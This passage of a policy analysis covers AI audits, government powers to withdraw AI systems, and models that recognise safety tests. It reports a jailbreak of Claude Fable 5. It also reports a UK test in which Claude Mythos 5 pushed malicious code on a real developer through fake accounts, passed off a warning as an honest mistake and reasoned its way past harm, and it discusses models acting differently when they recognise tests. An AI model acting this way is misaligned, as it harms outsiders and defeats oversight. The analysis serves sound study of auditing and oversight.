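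Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to replace voluntary promises with mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. The accord met neither request. The House sent the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) to two committees the day it was introduced, and it does not appear to have come to a vote.

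### Assurance levels and an industry body

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades of audit for frontier developers, which they call AI Assurance Levels. The grades range from an examination of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to give reliable results even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. These grades would answer Desai's complaint that two companies can keep the same promise with very different audits, because a shallow audit would have to be labeled with a low grade.

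The number would measure how thoroughly the auditor had looked, not how safe the company was. Companies would be tempted to blur that distinction in their advertising, much as vendors of hiring software did with New York's bias audits. Someone would also have to demand a high level. An insurer or a large customer could do so, and a law could require one for the most capable models, but the accord doesn't mention any level.

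Buyers can already choose a private product that goes partway toward this. Desai praises the product, which is offered jointly by the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents). It combines a standard security examination with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Retesting makes sense because these systems change so often. But the people recommending it earn more when clients need four rounds of testing a year, so an independent study of whether the extra rounds find anything would be more persuasive than their endorsement.

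An industry standards body could take the choice of auditor away from each company. American stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It is funded by fees from the firms it examines, but those firms cannot choose a more lenient examiner, and the authority can fine them or expel them from the business. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. A government regulator also oversees the authority. An AI body that relied on the accord would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight, so a company that disliked a finding could leave.

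The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they write those standards alone, they will probably set requirements that all six already meet. They could also use the meetings to address the conflict of interest in choosing and paying their own auditors, without waiting for Congress. The companies could put their audit fees into a common fund, let an independent body assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of the checks. The cost would be negligible for companies of this size, and any company that refused would have to explain why it needed to choose its own auditor.

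## Government powers to restrict or withdraw an AI system

The pollution audits in Gujarat worked partly because the regulator could close a factory. Some governments now have similar powers over AI systems. When a government uses these powers, the company usually has to change its behaviour. The cases differ mainly in how good the government's evidence was, how long it took to act and whether outsiders could check its reasons.

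### Rite Aid's ban from face recognition

From at least 2012 until 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops. The software compared camera images of customers with a watchlist of people the company suspected of theft or other offences, and alerted staff when it found a match. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Rite Aid of running a covert surveillance programme without testing it properly.

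Over five days, the system mistakenly sent more than 900 alerts for the same person to more than 130 shops between New York and Seattle, according to CBS News. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC said that women and Black, Asian and Latino customers faced a higher risk of false matches.

Most of the faults the FTC identified were management failures. Rite Aid used low-quality pictures, did not track how often the alerts were wrong, and did not train its staff to expect mistakes. Its later software let employees report a bad match, but the company did not make sure they did. An investigator could learn most of this from the company's records and staff, without examining the software's internals.

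A federal judge signed the settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), on 23 February 2024. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars the company from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or on its websites for five years. It gave the company 45 days to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms built from them, and required it to tell other companies that had received the pictures to do the same. Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* reports that the chief executive must also certify every year that the company is obeying the order.

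The deletion requirement goes further than most remedies for a faulty AI system, because a company that only promises to stop using a system can keep the software and turn it back on when people stop paying attention.

However, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. The company announced the change in July 2020, after Reuters journalists sent it the findings of their own investigation. Publicity therefore probably ended the surveillance, and the order, more than three years later, kept Rite Aid from resuming it.

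The ban should run until early 2029, but it now restricts little because Rite Aid went bankrupt for a second time and closed its last shops in October 2025. The order also covers the company's successors, but not other retailers. Those retailers could still learn from the FTC's complaint which practices it considered unfair, and the general law against unfair business practices that the FTC relied on applies to them too.

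### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act connects audits to enforcement more routinely. It requires yearly audits of every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover, among other things, the algorithms that choose what people see on services such as TikTok and YouTube.

Each platform hires and pays its own auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and it bars auditors that have recently sold the platform related services or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. These rules are stricter than anything in the White House accord, but a platform can still choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

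If the audit's grade is anything less than "positive", the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must either carry out each one or justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead. The European Commission receives these documents, and it can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The first audits came out in late 2024, and several large platforms received a negative overall grade. Failing a single obligation is enough for a negative grade, so the grade alone doesn't show whether a platform has one minor fault or ignores serious risks.

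The effects of the audits are much harder to determine. Platforms write their own accounts of how they responded, and can list changes they had already planned. The next year's auditor can check that a change happened but will struggle to establish why. It is hard to find a published case where a platform changed a recommendation algorithm because an auditor told it to.

The Commission's own investigations have had clearer effects. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The company had not first assessed the risks, including addiction, as the Act requires. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission's action constrained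 what TikTok could offer, although it concerned a feature of an app and came before the first audits were published.

The first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, did not originate in an audit either. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits were published. The fine concerned misleading account verification, poor information about advertising and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The audits may still give the Commission useful evidence, and a platform that expects an audit may correct some faults beforehand. But so far the power to investigate and punish seems to have achieved more than the annual audits.

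### The AI Act and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a provider to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows.

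OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems this year, may be the first companies to face these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December, though the decision may slip to January. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the breaches, including whether they affected any EU organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

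The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The breaches happened during tests, so the exemption might seem to rule out fines for them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied to these incidents at all.

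The Commission also has an argument, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading explains the reference to development, which would otherwise apply to little. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a model the company has not yet released.

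The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they meant the tests to stay inside a closed environment. The best-known breaches also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the companies may dispute whether the Commission can fine them for conduct before it had those powers.

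If the companies' reading prevails, the EU's strongest power over AI will not cover the stage at which the most serious agent incidents of 2026 occurred. SB 53 has a similar gap. The exemption exists for a good reason, since without it regulators could burden every university experiment. It would be easier to defend if it ended when an experiment affected someone outside the laboratory.

### How two Claude models went offline

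The US government acted much faster in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The government then learned of the finding partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same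 day.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune, Trump's adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

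Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign users everywhere, including some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone.

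The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the government's tests.

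The order constrained Anthropic, which objected to withdrawing the models and did so only because it had to. The new classifier addressed the technique that Amazon had found, but it will not prevent other jailbreaks, which Anthropic considers probably impossible to eliminate.

### Whether the evidence justified the shutdown

The government has not published its evidence, so most of what is known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It says every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

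If this is right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers, who could get them elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar tools were available. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

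Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Amazon had found a small gap in those safeguards within days, and officials could reasonably fear that somebody would soon find a larger one. That risk supports the government's case better than the demonstration itself does. A short pause to investigate might have been sensible even if the first example was harmless.

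Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A narrow jailbreak is a fairly weak reason to override those results. If every narrow jailbreak led to a withdrawal, no developer could keep a model on sale for long.

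Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic is now developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. Such a scale would be useful, but the companies whose products could be withdrawn under it should not be the only ones writing it.

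The jailbreak may also have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of links to China. If the report is right, the government may have had stronger reasons that it did not put in the letter.

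### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. The White House's cyber and science offices had asked it to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. The preview on 26 June went to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

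No specific fault in GPT-5.6 appears to have prompted the request. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the model was its best yet at cybersecurity but had not reached the highest risk level in its internal policy. It also said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that was supposed to make this process voluntary. It called for a framework under which companies would share powerful models with the government before release, and it expressly did not authorise compulsory licences. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a licensing system without a basis in law. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

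The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it, and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), so Trump's opponents are not the only ones making this complaint.

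### Speed, secrecy and political control

The table compares the restrictions for which the outcome is known.

| System | What the government acted on | How quickly it acted | How long the restriction lasts or lasted | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid's face recognition | An FTC investigation | More than three years after use ended | Five years | A detailed complaint |
| TikTok Lite rewards | A missing risk assessment | TikTok suspended them two days after proceedings opened | Permanent in the EU | Announcements and a published decision |
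| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak that Amazon reported | One day after Jassy told Bessent | About 19 days for Fable 5 | Officials' comments |
| GPT-5.6 | No specific fault that is publicly known | Before general release | About two weeks | A general reference to security |

Governments need to act faster on a model with dangerous abilities than on a shop's cameras. If Fable 5 had really given any member of the public the means to attack a power grid, a three-year investigation would have been too slow to help. A government needs some way to stop a model before the dispute over it is settled.

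The TikTok Lite case shows that a government can act quickly without acting in secret. The Commission identified the legal duty it thought TikTok had broken and gave the company a chance to reply before it imposed a suspension. By contrast, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Officials can keep instructions for a jailbreak from the public and still give them to the company that has to fix it.

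Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Before June, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's recklessness in responding to the fault.

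Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives personalities a larger part. It cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that, if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, "an attitude fix" might be enough. If that is accurate, the company's attitude affected whether millions of people could use a product. The security concern may still have been real, and a company that dismisses a warning may deserve less trust. But officials should be able to explain such a decision in terms of the model itself.

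The legal basis was also weak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export rules for models that people use over the internet. No court appears to have tested that view before the controls ended.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, describes how a president could abuse such a system by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by delaying a company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened, and the Center is a longstanding critic of Trump. The risk would exist under any president who could approve models in private.

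Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and does not want to abolish the power to act. The article proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a chance for Congress to overrule them. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Adding a time limit would be useful because it would force the government to produce evidence within a few weeks or let the model return.

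### The federal testing centre

A small division of the US Commerce Department could supply those technical facts. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tested the new Fable 5 safeguards in June. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, it would have been a good argument against the order, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them.

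Outsiders now have little chance of checking the centre's conclusions, because it has stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The investigation relied on two anonymous former officials. The centre had no permanent director. It hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

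Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan in October to transfer three senior officials from the testing agency to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The adviser and the director lead the offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

Supporters of the arrangement say closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also help coordinate decisions, which might have prevented some of the confusion in June. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that the White House or the technology industry disliked. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. The more immediate problem is that nobody outside the government could tell if someone had. Publishing test results again, with dangerous details removed,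 would largely solve this.

### Whether inspections reduce harm

Case studies can't establish how well this kind of power works in general, because governments tend to act against companies already in trouble. Workplace safety again provides better evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) is based on a programme in which California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection.

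The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. This is good evidence that inspection reduces harm, and it weakens the common objection that inspection does so only by damaging business.

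The lottery assigned inspections but not fines, so the study can't separate their effects. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland et al., 2012) found that injuries in Pennsylvania fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, while inspections without a penalty had no such effect. This suggests that fines matter, but they may not explain the whole difference, because inspectors fine the workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have the most to improve.

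An AI regulator could copy parts of California's programme. There are too few frontier developers to choose among them by lottery, but an inspector could examine randomly chosen training runs or tests, so that a company could not prepare only the ones it expected to show. Like the accord's auditors, the inspector could concentrate on facts that are easy to check, such as whether staff responded to alerts in time. The regulator could fine a company for failing such a check without first having to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

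## Safety tests that a model can recognise

Random inspections make it harder for a company to prepare for a check, but the model may still behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Many AI models can now recognise a safety test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. A test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is.

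Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because the company's engineers had written software that detected the test and cut emissions while it ran. An AI model could similarly come to behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it. Developers train models on many artificial exercises, and a model may learn to behave more cautiously in any situation that resembles one.

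### How recognition hides failures

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An auditor runs 500 tests. The model recognises 400 of them and passes them all. It misbehaves in 2% of the other 100, so the auditor should expect two failures instead of the ten expected if the model recognised none of the tests. The auditor would estimate the failure rate at 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate.

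| Share of tests recognised | Expected failures in 500 tests | Apparent failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2% | About 1 in 24,000 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 61% |

Running more tests does not help. With 5,000 tests, the auditor would expect 20 failures, a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The table also shows how a new model can seem to improve when it hasn't. If it recognises 95% of tests and its predecessor recognised 80%, its test failures will fall by three quarters even if both models misbehave equally often in use.

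The example assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as ordinary use, that the auditor notices every failure, and that one test's result does not affect another's. It also assumes the model is no better at recognising the tests it would otherwise fail. That last assumption is doubtful, because a scenario that offers a model an easy chance to do something terrible is probably one of the easiest to recognise as a test. If so, the auditor would see fewer than two failures.

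An auditor who knew which tests the model had failed to recognise could count only those. Two failures in 100 such tests would correctly estimate the failure rate at 2%, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

A model can also look worse than it is if it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may do things it would avoid if it thought a real person could be hurt. This is more likely when the model doesn't also suspect that someone is checking its conduct, since that suspicion tends to improve its results.

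### How well models recognise tests and testers

In 2025 Needham and colleagues, from the MATS research programme and the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a collection of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, with chats and agent tasks also equally represented. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test transcript and one real one, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

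Those models are now well out of date, and the study asked them a question that a model at work might never consider. More recent evidence suggests that asking makes a large difference. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of the models' conduct. Claude Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that the exercise might be such a test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time.

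Another AI model invented the tool responses in these exercises, and newer OpenAI models were much more likely to notice. GPT-5.5 stated that the responses were fake in fewer than 10% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and GPT-6 Astra in 89%.

Models may also react to who is running the test. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of what they call user awareness. They worked with Transluce, a research group that examines AI models. Some coding tools include the user's email address in the text the model reads, and a model can identify some authors from their writing style alone. According to the newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026), the study tested 24 models on four tasks, using 280 identities.

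Some models expressed less confidence about their own behaviour, reasoned more often and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. The changes were small and varied between models and individuals, but they often occurred even when the model did not mention recognising anyone, so an auditor who relied on the model's reasoning could miss them. A model might also be more willing to help a famous auditor with something dangerous than to help a stranger. Auditors could easily remove most of the clues by using anonymous accounts, though their writing style would remain.

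### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In the best-documented case of models confusing a test with reality, they treated real targets as part of the test. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

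Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at 9 of its 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. The results are therefore better evidence of the model's inclinations than of the risk from a product on sale.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some runs of the exercise mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in seven of its ten runs with this error.

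In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a software project, treating it as connected to its target without properly checking. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried again. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

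The developer never accepted the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that unusual network traffic alerted the institute, which found no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that the model had mistaken real people for fictional ones and would have stopped if it had recognised its mistake.

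### What the replays found

The institute tested that explanation by replaying the run. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, because it can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They replaced words that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that the model could not hurt anyone. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation.

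Telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. About four statements were enough for it to usually answer correctly, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The replays are strong evidence that the model did not continue the attack because of a simple mistake about the facts.

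A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such a rule in the task's instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably. The replays also began after Mythos 5 had settled on its target, which may matter because XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made models less likely to attack, but that they almost never stopped once they had begun.

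The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for concluding that the developer was not real. In the most common, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human developers keep. In another, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year was correct. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it had to reason badly to do so, but they lacked the training information that could confirm this.

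Mythos 5 was the worst case, but all seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Even so, an auditor who interviews a model about right and wrong may learn little about what it will do during a long task.

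The institute concludes that auditors should take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model says it knows that nothing is real. That seems right, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person. The evidence comes mainly from the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Anthropic, which shared its findings with the institute during the investigation, also has an interest in how people interpret those findings. METR is due to review the transcripts independently.

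### Why newer models attacked less

The institute built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July run was a fluke. Each gave a model a hacking exercise with a specified target and a history of failed attempts, and the institute measured whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows the results and the main reason that appears in the models' reasoning when they did not try.

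| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
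| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because the model mostly held back when an attack looked difficult, and it might behave worse if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

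Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement. The institute says it cannot confidently credit training, since the models may have behaved well only because they recognised the test.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, Mythos 5.1 was as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never did so when it recognised a test. To bring the attack rate down from 60% to one attack in 300 runs, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of the tests. That seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, all the scenarios ran in the same simulator, and a model that could spot the simulator's peculiarities might recognise almost every test, with or without mentioning it.

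It is also possible that caution made the newer models more suspicious. A model that checks whether its plan would hurt somebody examines its situation more closely, so it is more likely to recognise that the situation is contrived. In that case, recognition would accompany good behaviour without causing it. Researchers could test this by removing the clues that newer models recognise. If the attacks returned, recognition was responsible for the good results; otherwise, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

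A test that a model recognises may also overstate the risk. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs while usually stating that its tools' responses were fake, so it might be more careful in a real network. But its instructions did not permit it to attack those targets in the simulation either.

### More realistic tests

Auditors can try to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. This gets harder as models improve, because one mistake is enough for a model to recognise the test. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be very informative.

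Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The July exercise used a real internet connection, which is how a real developer came under attack. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access in such tests. This protects outsiders but gives the models another clue that they are being tested. An auditor could compromise by copying real websites into a closed network, though a model may detect that a copy is incomplete or out of date.

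An auditor also cannot easily confirm that a test was realistic enough. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously. It called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it didn't know, as Mythos 5's jump from 2% to 45% showed.

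### Sampling from real use

An auditor can avoid artificial tests by examining what the model does in ordinary work. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in a similar way, by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check also revealed faults that tests on old applications had missed.

Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed signs of this in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. This is far below the rates in the institute's exercises, though the models and methods differed. But such cases matter because a model that mistakes real work for a simulation could repeat what Mythos 5 did in July.

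Sampling works best for common problems. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of finding an example. Software can do most of the reading, but it can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

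The records also contain users' private conversations and companies' confidential work, so developers have good reasons not to hand them to outsiders. Sampling finds a failure only after it has happened, when the model may already have hurt somebody. It is a useful check on earlier test results, but it can't replace testing before release.

### Inspecting a model's internals

Researchers with white-box access can look for signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly recognition of a test affected what the model did. A score of at least 6 means that recognition appeared to influence a particular choice.

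cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80% in the worked example. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the choice it changes may have nothing to do with safety.

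The post credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure recognition but criticises it for barely estimating the effect. Readers can't tell whether recognising tests made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism. In the worked example, an auditor who knew that the model recognised 80% of tests would still need to know how it behaved in the other 20% to calculate the true failure rate.

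Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by finding the internal signal associated with tests, weakening it and running the same tests again. If the model then misbehaves more, the original results overstated its safety. This is probably the most direct method available, but weakening the signal can also disturb other behaviour. The signal may instead represent something related, such as fiction or danger, and researchers may miss other ways in which the model recognises a test. Auditors have used internal inspection to help uncover an objective that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, but they cannot yet be sure of finding everything relevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

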